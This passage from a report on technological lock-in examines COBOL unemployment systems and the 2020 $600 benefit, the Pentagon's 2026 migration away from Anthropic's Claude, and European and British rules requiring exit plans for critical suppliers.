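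Even the first signs of trouble were easy to misread. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive said, as reassurance, that for several months the 2006 loans had performed as expected and much like subprime loans in the recession at the start of the decade. But the economy was still growing in 2006, so recession-like performance could also have been a warning.

The difference between Moody's and Zillow probably came from who bore the losses as well as from how quickly feedback arrived. Zillow owned the houses, so its mistakes reduced its own profits. Moody's had collected its fee by the time a rating failed, and investors bore the loss. With faster feedback, Moody's would have learned sooner that its ratings were wrong, but it would still have risked losing deals by tightening them.

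Moody's conduct during the downgrades gives some support to this. In the autumn of 2007, the head of its American derivatives group asked her managers to explain why their market share had fallen.

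## State unemployment computers and the $600 payment of 2020

In March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic closed businesses across the United States, many lawmakers wanted to raise unemployment benefits to each worker's former pay but no higher. State governments pay these benefits, and they said it would take months to set up their old computer systems to do this. Like the investors who relied on Moody's models when they bought triple-A mortgage securities, Congress depended on systems it had not built and did not control. It instead added $600 a week to everyone's benefit, and most recipients ended up with more than they had earned at work.

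### Decades of patches

Unemployment insurance replaces part of the wages of people who lose their jobs. Under a framework dating from 1935, the federal government sets broad rules and funds administration, while each state sets its own benefits and runs its own offices and computers. In late 2019 the average benefit was $378 a week, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020).

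Every state once ran its benefits on programs written in COBOL, a language for business software that dates from 1959. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026), Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, counts 28 states that still did in 2020. He pieced the list together from emails to officials, news reports and a job advertisement. Other counts differ widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* gives twelve states, while the Associated Press' *States’ old systems struggle to pay out the extra $600 in unemployment* (2020) puts the share at about two-thirds.

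The difficulty came from what states had added to their programs over the years, not from COBOL, which can do anything a newer language can. Over half a century, programmers had updated and extended Wisconsin's system many times, and it had grown to about 8.6 million lines of code. When Congress raised benefits by $25 a week in 2009, many states had to set up separate payment systems for the increase, according to Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020).

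Each addition was an operational commitment. It delivered the new benefit but left more code for the next programmer to understand before changing anything. Anyone who wanted to replace the system would have to reproduce all the rules in its code, so every patch probably made another patch look more sensible than starting again. Sydow and colleagues look for this kind of self-reinforcing mechanism. Meanwhile, the people who knew the code were retiring, and before the pandemic a single programmer maintained Colorado's system.

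Some limits had been harmless for decades. Connecticut's system could not make a weekly payment of more than three digits, but no state's maximum benefit had reached $1,000.

The old systems also performed well in ordinary years. In 2019 fewer than 2.5% of claims took longer than 70 days to pay, and Navarrete found that this share was smaller in the COBOL states than in the others. The Department of Labor uses such figures to measure states' performance, and nothing in them gave it reason to worry about COBOL.

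### Former pay or a flat sum

The table shows what was at stake, using a simplified state that pays half of a worker's former wages with no upper limit.

| Former weekly pay | State benefit | With a flat $600 | With $600, capped at former pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $850 | $500 |
| $800 | $400 | $1,000 | $800 |
| $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $1,600 | $800 | $1,400 | $1,400 |

In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 4143* (2020), Ron Wyden, who negotiated for the Senate Democrats, said he had first proposed replacing each worker's wages. He said Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia replied that the states could not administer this. The negotiators then based the payment on averages. Adding $600 to the average state benefit gave $978 a week, roughly the average worker's full wage.

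Wyden told this story in July 2020, during an argument over renewing the payment, so he had a motive to blame Scalia. But his opponents agreed with him about the computers. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wrote in June that, by the states' own estimate, they would have needed six to eight months to get their computers ready for a cap. CBN's *4 GOP Senators Sound Alarm on 'Drafting Error' in Coronavirus Relief Bill* reports that a Democratic aide gave a reporter the same explanation at the time of the vote.

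States already based each worker's benefit on past earnings, so Reuters can't have been quite right to report that the mainframes could not calculate a different payment for each worker. The hard part was changing the calculation. The Department of Labor also told Congress that states would struggle to get the information they needed, a problem that new software alone would not have solved.

On 25 March, the Senate voted on an amendment by Ben Sasse, a Republican from Nebraska, to cap each person's total benefit at their average weekly wage before they lost their job. The amendment needed 60 votes and failed, 48 to 48. The transcript in the Congressional Record, *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020), is named after an unrelated tax bill that the Senate used to carry the relief package. One Democrat, Joe Manchin, voted for the cap, and two Republicans, Susan Collins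 and Cory Gardner, voted against it. Four Republicans were absent, but their votes would have brought the total only to 52. The Senate then passed the whole package, known as the CARES Act, by 96 votes to 0.

### Who gained and who waited

Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated in *Unemployment Benefit Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (NBER, 2020) that two-thirds of unemployed workers were receiving more than their lost earnings, and a fifth at least twice as much. The median worker received 134% of former pay. Republicans feared that this would discourage people from going back to work, but *Unemployment Insurance* (Pandya, 2021), a legal account of the programme, cites several studies that found little evidence that it did.

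The old systems also delayed payments, and many people waited months to receive anything. Navarrete tried to measure how this affected the economy. He compared card spending in the 28 COBOL states with spending in the other 22, before and after the declaration of a national emergency on 13 March 2020. His data cover about a tenth of American credit and debit card spending. He controlled for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected every state on the same day, and attributed the remaining gap to the old systems.

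Through the end of 2020, spending fell 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose 2.1 points more there. Navarrete calculates that the old systems reduced the country's output by at least $40 billion between April and July.

However, states did not end up with COBOL at random. COBOL states were more likely to vote Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more. When Navarrete adjusted for each state's 2016 presidential vote, the spending gap of 4.1 points shrank by nearly a third. Further adjustments lowered it only to 2.4 points. But an election result is a rough measure of caution, and a better measure might change the estimate again.

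The effect also seems surprisingly large for states whose recorded delays were only slightly worse. In later work that Navarrete cites, Ganong and colleagues estimated that the $600 payment raised total consumer spending by 2.7%. Cards account for about half of consumer spending, so a gap of 2.8 points in card spending would be about half as large as the effect of the entire payment. Navarrete points out that the records leave out the time people spent trying to file a claim and don't show how far beyond 70 days a payment was delayed.

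Research on individuals supports the direction of his result, though not necessarily its size. Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for unemployment benefits cut their spending by about half the income they had lost.

Newer software did not guarantee prompt payment either. Florida had already replaced its COBOL system, but by mid-April it had processed only 4% of the claims it had received since the pandemic began.

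### How much the computers decided

The limits of the state computers may have prevented Congress from using a formula, but Congress could still have picked a flat amount other than $600. States could have programmed $300 just as easily, and Congress chose that amount in December 2020. In the simplified state above, a $300 payment would have given the worker who used to earn $500 a week a total of $550 instead of $850, and the worker who used to earn $1,200 a total of only $900.

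Some people preferred the larger sum for reasons that had nothing to do with computers. On the day of the vote, Democratic senator Dick Durbin argued that ordinary benefits were usually too small to keep a family together, and he welcomed what he called "unemployment benefits on steroids" (Congressional Record (2020)). The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the cap unfair. Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, regarded the $600 as a public health measure because it let people stay at home. So the Senate might have rejected Sasse's cap even if every state had had a new system. But Wyden's opening offer suggests that Democrats would have accepted some kind of wage formula if states had been able to run one.

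No state tested the estimate of six to eight months. State officials were handling record numbers of claims and would have been blamed for a failure, so they had good reason to be cautious. But the estimate is believable, because states struggled with simpler tasks. Connecticut was still reprogramming its system for the flat $600 in mid-April. The following winter, Iowa needed more than a month of programming just to extend existing benefits, according to *COBOL programming language behind Iowa’s unemployment system over 60 years old* (Steppe, 2021).

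Rhode Island, however, bypassed its old computers by building a separate cloud-based system to pay the $600 within ten days of the CARES Act. Rhode Island is small, and paying everyone the same amount is much easier than applying a formula. Still, its success suggests that some states might have been able to calculate a cap outside the old system instead of rewriting it.

If the estimate was right, a cap that Congress ordered in late March would have been ready between late September and late November. The $600 payments were due to end on 31 July, so no amount of money would have made a cap possible that spring. A cap for the autumn was still possible, though expensive. Congress could have paid the flat sum first and told states to start programming a formula for later. It did give states $1 billion for administration, but in July Democratic aides said they knew of no substantial changes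 that would make a formula easier to run, according to NPR's *State Unemployment Agencies Could Take Months To Adapt To WH Proposal* (2020).

### The formula returns in July

On 23 July, with the $600 about to expire, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin proposed replacing it with benefits worth about 70% of former wages. The Department of Labor had told Congress in May that it "strongly" opposed such a change because states could hardly carry it out. Wyden, who in March had wanted benefits to replace wages, now said a plan with so much added complexity was "designed to fail".

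The administration in March and the Democrats in July each cited the condition of the computers as a reason to reject a wage formula. The objection suited the side making it each time, just as the railway officer's advice to Conrad in 1914 had suited the officer.

The states' association now said that most states would need eight to 20 weeks, much less than six to eight months, perhaps because the estimate left out the slowest states or the formula was different. The Republican bill, the HEALS Act, allowed for some of the delay. *Summary of UI Provisions in the HEALS Act* (2020) describes a flat $200 a week in August and September, then 70% of wages from October. States that weren't ready could get a waiver for up to two months. Counting from the end of July, states would have had about nine weeks to prepare, or 18 with the waiver, close to the association's range.

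Nobody found out whether the timetable would have worked, because the two parties could not agree on how much to pay, and the $600 lapsed. On 6 August the Republican senator Rob Portman proposed continuing it for one week while they negotiated. Wyden objected, partly because states could not switch benefits off and on that quickly, as the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2020) shows. Congress revived the supplement as a flat $300 in late December, nine months after the vote on the cap, which was longer than the states had originally said they would need.

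### Ten years of warnings

In April 2010, Lee (2010), who ran Washington State's employment department and was president of the states' association, told the Senate Finance Committee that the average state unemployment computer system was 23 years old. She said the old systems created extra work, especially when states had to adjust benefits. The association had asked Congress for $500 million to modernise the systems.

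More warnings followed. Forty states contributed to NASWA's survey, *A National View of UI IT Systems* (2010), and Congress's auditor, the GAO, repeated its findings in *Department of Labor Could Further Facilitate Modernization of States’ Unemployment Insurance Systems* (2012). In 2013 NELP, Evermore's organisation, put the systems' average age at 26 years, three years older than in 2010, which suggests that states had replaced very few of them. In a 2017 survey, nearly four in five state agencies described their technology as "barely functional" or in need of improvement.

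People disagree about whether money was the main obstacle. Lee blamed chronic federal underfunding, and the Bipartisan Policy Center reports that federal money for administration fell 30% between 1999 and 2019, after adjusting for inflation. But according to the Associated Press, many states neglected to upgrade even though the 2009 stimulus package included money for it. GAO's audit can't settle the question, because states could spend federal money on several purposes and did not have to report what they spent on modernisation.

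The timing of federal funding also discouraged states from replacing their computer systems. Part of the funding rises and falls with the number of claims, so states received less in good years, when their staff had time to build new systems, and more in recessions, when staff were too busy paying claims.

States also found the work itself difficult. They told GAO that they lacked technical experts. AI tools for converting old government code did not yet exist. Some states tried to share the cost by building a common system, but their laws and procedures differed, and newly elected governors sometimes did not want to cooperate.

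Replacing the systems might have cost much less than the damage did. Wisconsin signed a four-year contract for $16.5 million in 2021, and Navarrete calculates that 28 such contracts would cost less than $500 million, about what the states had requested in 2010. The real total could be much higher, since software projects often run over budget and California has far more claims than Wisconsin. But if both of his figures are right, modernisation was worth paying for as long as the chance of a $40 billion loss exceeded one in 80.

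This comes closer than the earlier cases to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, because people knew of a better alternative and had estimated its cost. However, a governor who replaced a working system took on the cost and the risk of a public failure, while much of the benefit would go to Congress, which would have a wider choice of emergency laws. Congress could have paid for the replacements itself, but in 2010 it had no plans for a wage formula and little reason to notice that it couldn't have one.

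In June 2022, GAO added unemployment insurance to its list of high-risk government programmes. By late 2023 New Jersey had made its system much easier for claimants to use, according to WPG Talk Radio's *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID*, but the system still ran on COBOL.

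## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In March 2026, the United States Defense Department gave itself six months to remove an AI model called Claude from its systems, while military staff were using it in operations against Iran. States had no such deadline for replacing their unemployment computers. Organisations seldom withdraw an AI model that works well, so the removal is rare evidence of how hard it is to take one out of an agency's operations.

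Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, barred customers from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and argued that a model with extra restrictions might stop working in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law does not account for AI, which could greatly extend what the government does with data it is already allowed to collect (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). When Anthropic refused the new terms in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in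 San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had penalised it mainly for criticising the government (Deutscher, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader law. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The second ruling left the ban in force, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

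### How the dependence formed

A commercial AI model has to pass strict security reviews before staff can use it on a classified network. Claude was the first of the leading models to get through. It arrived in 2024 through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a company that makes software for the military, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* Until early 2026, it was the only large language model publicly known to be running on those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

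By July 2025, when Anthropic announced a defence contract worth $200 million, Claude already had little competition on the classified networks. A March 2026 Reuters report in Air Force Times, based on accounts from current and former officials and contractors, describes strong adoption. Staff used Claude to analyse information, handle classified material and help plan operations. Programmers across the Pentagon wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Others built agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, to sift through large amounts of data.

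The dependence was probably deepest in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, as retired general Jack Shanahan explained to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It included prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code. A prompt that gets good answers from one model may get poor ones from another, so replacing the model means retesting the prompts and rewriting some.

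Each prompt or agent was an operational commitment, and the commitments reinforced one another. An analyst who wanted help from a language model on a classified network had only one available. As she used it, she learned which requests it handled badly and which answers she had to check, which is a learning effect. The prompts, agents and security approvals were all fitted to the same model, so each was more useful alongside the others. These are two of the mechanisms that Sydow and colleagues look for. These mechanisms had operated for less than two years, whereas state programmers had been patching their unemployment systems for half a century.

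Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon or issue a command to one. The agents that developers built to sift data suggest that some staff went beyond chatbot use, but people still made the decisions. The case is therefore only a partial test of what would happen if AI ran the operations, because an organisation would then have to replace the system that makes its routine decisions as well as the one that summarises its information.

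### When the department noticed

The Pentagon's leaders seem to have recognised how much they relied on Claude only when they fell out with its maker, Anthropic. The two began to disagree over terms in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday AI tools. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as Maduro's capture. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

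Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote switch to turn Claude off, and government officials acknowledged in Judge Lin's court that the company had no such access to the deployed model. The appeals court replied that the department could not keep using an AI system that never changed, and that Anthropic would shape each new version through training. A military that wants the best available model also depends on what its supplier decides to build next, even if nobody can interfere with the copy it already has. Wisconsin, by contrast, could keep running the same COBOL code for decades if it had to.

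Officials relied heavily on Anthropic and were uncertain how to treat it. According to Deutscher, they indicated shortly before the ban that the company might count as essential to national security.

The department also apparently had no full list of where people used Claude. After the designation, it ordered contractors, including the major defence firms, to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products. The appeals court noted that Hegseth had preferred a "clean break" to the delay and expense of a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude by each main contractor. He may well have been right that an inquiry would take too long, but without one the department chose a deadline before it knew how much work there was to do.

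### What users and contractors expected to lose

On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. A week earlier, Hegseth had told contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic "effective immediately", but he also said that Anthropic would go on serving the department for a time (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Claude was then one of the main tools in Maven for military staff in the Middle East, according to The Next Web (2026). The department evidently did not think it could stop using Claude immediately.

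A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was simple. Replacing what people had built around Claude was harder. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it relied on Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers expected to lose the agents they had made. Some tasks went back to people at once, and one official said staff were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task they had previously given to Claude.

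The replacement systems also needed new security approvals. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

Retraining was harder to put a date on. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, expected the risk to rise slightly at first. Staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical errors would keep looking for them while the new model made different ones. The people who had built the most elaborate workflows would lose the most, because they had learned Claude's weaknesses well enough to work around them. This loss would not appear in any budget, just as the growing difficulty of switching to routine B did not appear in the accounts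 of the firm in the competency trap.

Most of these witnesses had a reason to stress the difficulty of removing Claude. Many spoke anonymously about a tool they liked and an order they resented, and the contractors who would have to do the work had little to gain by promising to finish it quickly. But several were describing work already under way, and an office that has gone back to Excel has clearly lost some capability.

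Some people responded by delaying. A Pentagon technologist said that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Delay was reasonable for each office on its own, because moving early would waste money if the ban ended. Contractors were already debating whether to dismantle their Claude systems in a way that would let them return quickly. But if every office had waited, none would have been ready in September. Theorists of path dependence would call this adaptive expectations, since each office acted on what it expected others to do.

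### Forecast and outcome

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the department would finish the move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By mid-October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

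The table counts all dates from the order of 6 March.

| Deadline, forecast or statement | Date | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| The department's deadline | 2 September 2026 | 180 |
| Michael's estimate that 90% had moved | 10 September 2026 | 188 |
| Michael's target for the rest | 30 September 2026 | 208 |
| Sankar's statement that use had ended | By 14 October 2026 | 222 at most |
| Saunders's forecast for certifying a replacement system | March to September 2027 | About 365 to 550 |

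The department missed its deadline, probably by about a month, but finished far sooner than Saunders had forecast, which was the following spring at the earliest.

Part of the gap may exist because Saunders was talking about replacing an existing system, whereas in Maven the platform stayed and Palantir changed the model inside it. Some uses of Claude may have needed a full recertification and others only a review of the new component. Nobody has published a breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the systems that moved by September were the kind Saunders meant.

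Other suppliers were also available soon. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. According to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026), generals were also calling small AI companies in April. Unlike Smith Corona when typewriters became obsolete, the department could turn to several firms that already made a close substitute for what it was giving up and were eager to sell it.

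The order also came from senior leadership and set a deadline. Staff who disliked it complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to a leaked memo reported by TechNews (2026). Reviewers may have approved the new models faster than they would have in an ordinary year. If so, the forecast may have been accurate for the usual process, and the department avoided part of the delay by setting that process aside. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also accepted more risk.

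### How complete the removal was

Michael did not say whether the 90% was a share of systems, users, contracts or something else, so it is unclear how much work remained. The last tenth of a migration often takes longer than its size suggests because people put off the awkward cases. However, Michael said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and Maven was the most prominent case.

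That statement is hard to date. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that as late as 8 June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI as replacements across classified systems. Maven may have switched models before the other systems did, or over the summer after the tests finished. Michael could also have meant that Palantir had changed the model most people used, even if some older workflows still relied on Claude. Sankar's later remark doesn't help date the change because it was about the situation in October.

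The date Palantir finished removing Claude from Maven affects what the case shows. If it finished by early summer, the work took only three or four months in one of the most entangled systems, and the people who warned Reuters in March overestimated the difficulty. If parts of Maven still used Claude in September, those people were roughly right about the rebuilding, and six months was barely enough even for a supplier with strong reasons to hurry. The public statements favour the earlier date, but both come from people with an interest in it. Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic. Palantir holds Maven-related contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion, so it would not want customers to think its platform depended on one model. But both men were in a position to know, and inventing a migration would have been risky because thousands of users could have contradicted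 them.

At least one part of the Defense Department was an exception. In June, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. That month, President Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that try to restrict how the government uses their models. The memorandum allowed limited waivers for pressing needs, and *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) gives the NSA's use of Mythos as the kind of case they covered. If the NSA kept its waiver, Sankar's statement holds only for the rest of the department. The waiver also suggests that officials did not consider the alternatives good enough for some work, whatever they thought of Anthropic's terms.

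### From one supplier to several

Asked about the change in September, Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". The supplier could just as easily have fallen behind its competitors, leaving military staff with an inferior model.

He was speaking partly with hindsight. In 2024 Claude was the only such model approved for classified work, and waiting for a second would have meant going without. The mistake, if there was one, came in the following year, when the department could have hurried a second model through its reviews while it used the first. OpenAI's readiness to sign within hours suggests this was feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether anyone proposed it at the time. If no one did, the reliance on Claude looks more like poor foresight than a known error left uncorrected.

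The department's remedy is to use several models. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be accurate, since companies released new models in between, but neither comes from a published test.

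Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, as long as someone keeps the alternatives working. Michael also said that each model has strengths that suit different missions. If the department gives targeting analysis to one model and translation to another, it will have more suppliers but may still depend on a single one for each task, with prompts and habits built around that model. To avoid this, staff would have to regularly run the same work on a second model, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong. The General Staff's eastern deployment plan lapsed because officers stopped doing that kind of upkeep. Federal purchasing rules on supplier lock-in address part of the problem, mainly through contract terms.

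Changing suppliers does not guarantee different terms. Scientific American reported that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use, but then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff.

Going back to Claude is becoming harder. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case, and a ruling for Anthropic would remove the legal obstacle. But Palantir and the department's developers have fitted their work to other models, and users have started to learn those models' faults. In March, contractors wondered whether to prepare for a quick return, and they were right that staying prepared indefinitely would mean paying to maintain two versions.

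The department replaced Claude in about seven months, which is good evidence that a large, well-funded agency can switch AI models when competitors are ready and its leaders insist. It is much weaker evidence that the agency could manage without AI, because it never tried to. The staff who returned to Excel in March could still do the work by hand, but Claude had arrived less than two years earlier, and fewer people might have the skill after relying on AI for longer. In September, one official with access to GenAI.mil said that anyone on the team who brought in work they had not run through AI at least once was not allowed into the office.

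## Rules that require banks and agencies to keep a way out

In March 2026 the Pentagon set a deadline for removing Claude before it knew all the places where people were using Claude. A bank in the European Union, by contrast, has to write and test a plan in advance for leaving an important technology supplier. Regulators introduced these duties to keep payments and accounts running when a supplier fails, and gave little thought to wider strategy. But the duties treat the ability to leave as something that needs regular upkeep.

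### Exit plans for European banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A cloud system that processes payments would almost certainly count, unlike an app for booking meeting rooms. A rented AI model that screens payments for fraud would also need an exit strategy if the bank considers the screening critical.

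The firm must be able to leave a supplier without interrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. Article 29 requires the firm to check, before it signs a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and what it would cost to use others. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

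The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a documented exit plan for each contract, based on plausible scenarios, with a timetable that fits the contract's terms for leaving. If a bank would need twelve months to approve and install a replacement, but its contract gives it only six months after termination, the plan cannot work. The bank must negotiate a longer transition or prepare the replacement sooner.

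Neither text specifies how often a firm must test its plan or what counts as passing. DORA requires plans to be "sufficiently tested", in proportion to the firm's size and risks. A bank could talk the plan through in a meeting, or it could run a far more revealing and expensive test by processing a week of real transactions on another supplier's system.

DORA also gives European supervisors power over the most important suppliers. The supervisors assess how easily customers can move data and applications elsewhere, and can recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. These fines do not apply to a supplier that cooperates fully but declines to follow a recommendation.

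### Stressed exits in Britain

The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA. The PRA's SS2/21, a statement of what it expects from firms, distinguishes two ways of leaving a supplier. In a stressed exit, the firm has to leave because the supplier has failed or become insolvent. In a planned exit, the firm chooses to leave for commercial, performance or strategic reasons. Firms need a strategy for both, but the PRA focuses on stressed exits, which it regards as a last resort when back-up arrangements have failed.

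The British approach covers all outsourced work, whereas DORA covers computing services. It is also more specific about timing. A firm should start its exit plan before it signs the contract, while it is still comparing suppliers and can ask what leaving would cost. It should define a successful exit in measurable terms, such as time and cost, and revise the plan when a new competitor appears. The PRA leaves the method to the firm, which might bring the work back in-house, move it to another supplier, or arrange to keep using the old technology temporarily.

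Some AI purchases may not count as outsourcing under this scheme, and the PRA gives "off-the-shelf" machine learning models as an example. It still expects equally robust controls if the purchase is important or risky, but the firm has to recognise that it is. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) explains that the statement was updated in March 2026 partly to clarify which arrangements count as material. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) says that rules applying from 18 March 2027 will also require firms to keep a register of those arrangements and send it to regulators.

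A register can show that many banks' exit plans depend on the same alternative provider, which no single plan would reveal. If twenty banks rely on one cloud company and all name the same competitor as their alternative, each plan may look feasible alone, but the competitor might not have room for all twenty in the same month.

### Free switching between cloud companies

Many smaller cloud customers cannot afford the lawyers and back-up systems that banks can. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), usually called the Data Act, puts duties on the cloud companies instead. A customer can give up to two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if that is not technically feasible.

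Since January 2024, cloud providers have been allowed to charge customers for switching only what the switch directly costs the provider. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching at all, including for transferring the data out. Customers may still have to pay engineers to test and reconnect their applications, pay two providers during the move, or rebuild a feature that the new provider doesn't offer (Nordqvist, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, 2026). Providers can also charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025).

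Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm would pay €40,000 to transfer its data, €300,000 for engineers and €200,000 to run both systems during the move. The ban saves it €40,000 out of €540,000, or about 7% of the switching cost. The ban would save a much larger share for a firm with huge amounts of data and simple software.

The ban also does little for a firm that wants to keep a second provider ready. It lowers the cost of a final move, but if the firm stays with its main provider and regularly copies data to another to rehearse for that move, the main provider can still pass on the cost of those transfers.

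Some of these rules may soon loosen under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission has proposed. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that it would exempt custom-made services from most of the switching duties if the customer signed the contract before 12 September 2025, along with the older contracts of small and medium-sized providers. Services that rent out basic computing power would get no exemption, and the ban on switching charges would apply to everyone. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The custom-made services that would be exempt are probably among the hardest to leave, because nobody else sells quite the same thing.

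### American agencies

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor for AI by seeking contract terms on moving data and models, passing on knowledge, and making licences and prices clear. These terms are useful, but a right to take data away does not mean anyone can use it elsewhere.

The memorandum exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks and systems for commanding troops. So it would not have covered the Pentagon's reliance on one model in its targeting software, but it would normally apply to a Defense Department office that bought AI to help with payroll.

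### How companies decide whether to stay

It is hard to tell whether exit duties work, because only a forced exit really tests a plan. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of a company that administered their policies, and published the good practices it found. These help other insurers improve their plans, but they don't show how many of the plans would have worked. The duties certainly cost money. Some firms told the PRA that implementing DORA had cost much more than the PRA expected its own reporting rules to cost.

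The evidence is better on what companies do without such duties. *Unlocking path dependencies in Business Process Outsourcing decision making* (Augustin, Heinzl and Dibbern, 2010) examined 21 contracts that handed a whole task, such as personnel administration or customer service, to a supplier. It drew on 31 interviews, held between 2006 and 2009, at 18 mostly German companies that had already decided what to do at the end of the contract. The companies extended 12 of the contracts, changed supplier in four cases, took the work back in three, and set up something else, such as a joint venture, in two.

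In 18 of the 21 cases, the people interviewed said another path would have been better, at least in the long run. The companies extended half of those 18 contracts anyway. Augustin and colleagues see this as evidence of lock-in, but their tables suggest a milder reading. The better path could mean managing the same supplier more firmly. Of the nine cases where the company saw a better path and stayed, it was satisfied with the results in six and dissatisfied in only one. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably say that most of these companies had sensibly decided against an expensive move.

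Dependence on the supplier does seem to have mattered. The table groups the contracts by how dependent the company said it was.

| Reported dependence on the supplier | Contracts | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 8 |
| Medium | 10 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are small, and the interviews took place after the decisions, when a manager who has renewed a disappointing contract has a reason to stress how hard it would have been to leave. Companies also reported more dependence when their own employees had moved to the supplier, which is easier to believe because those employees took their knowledge of the work with them.

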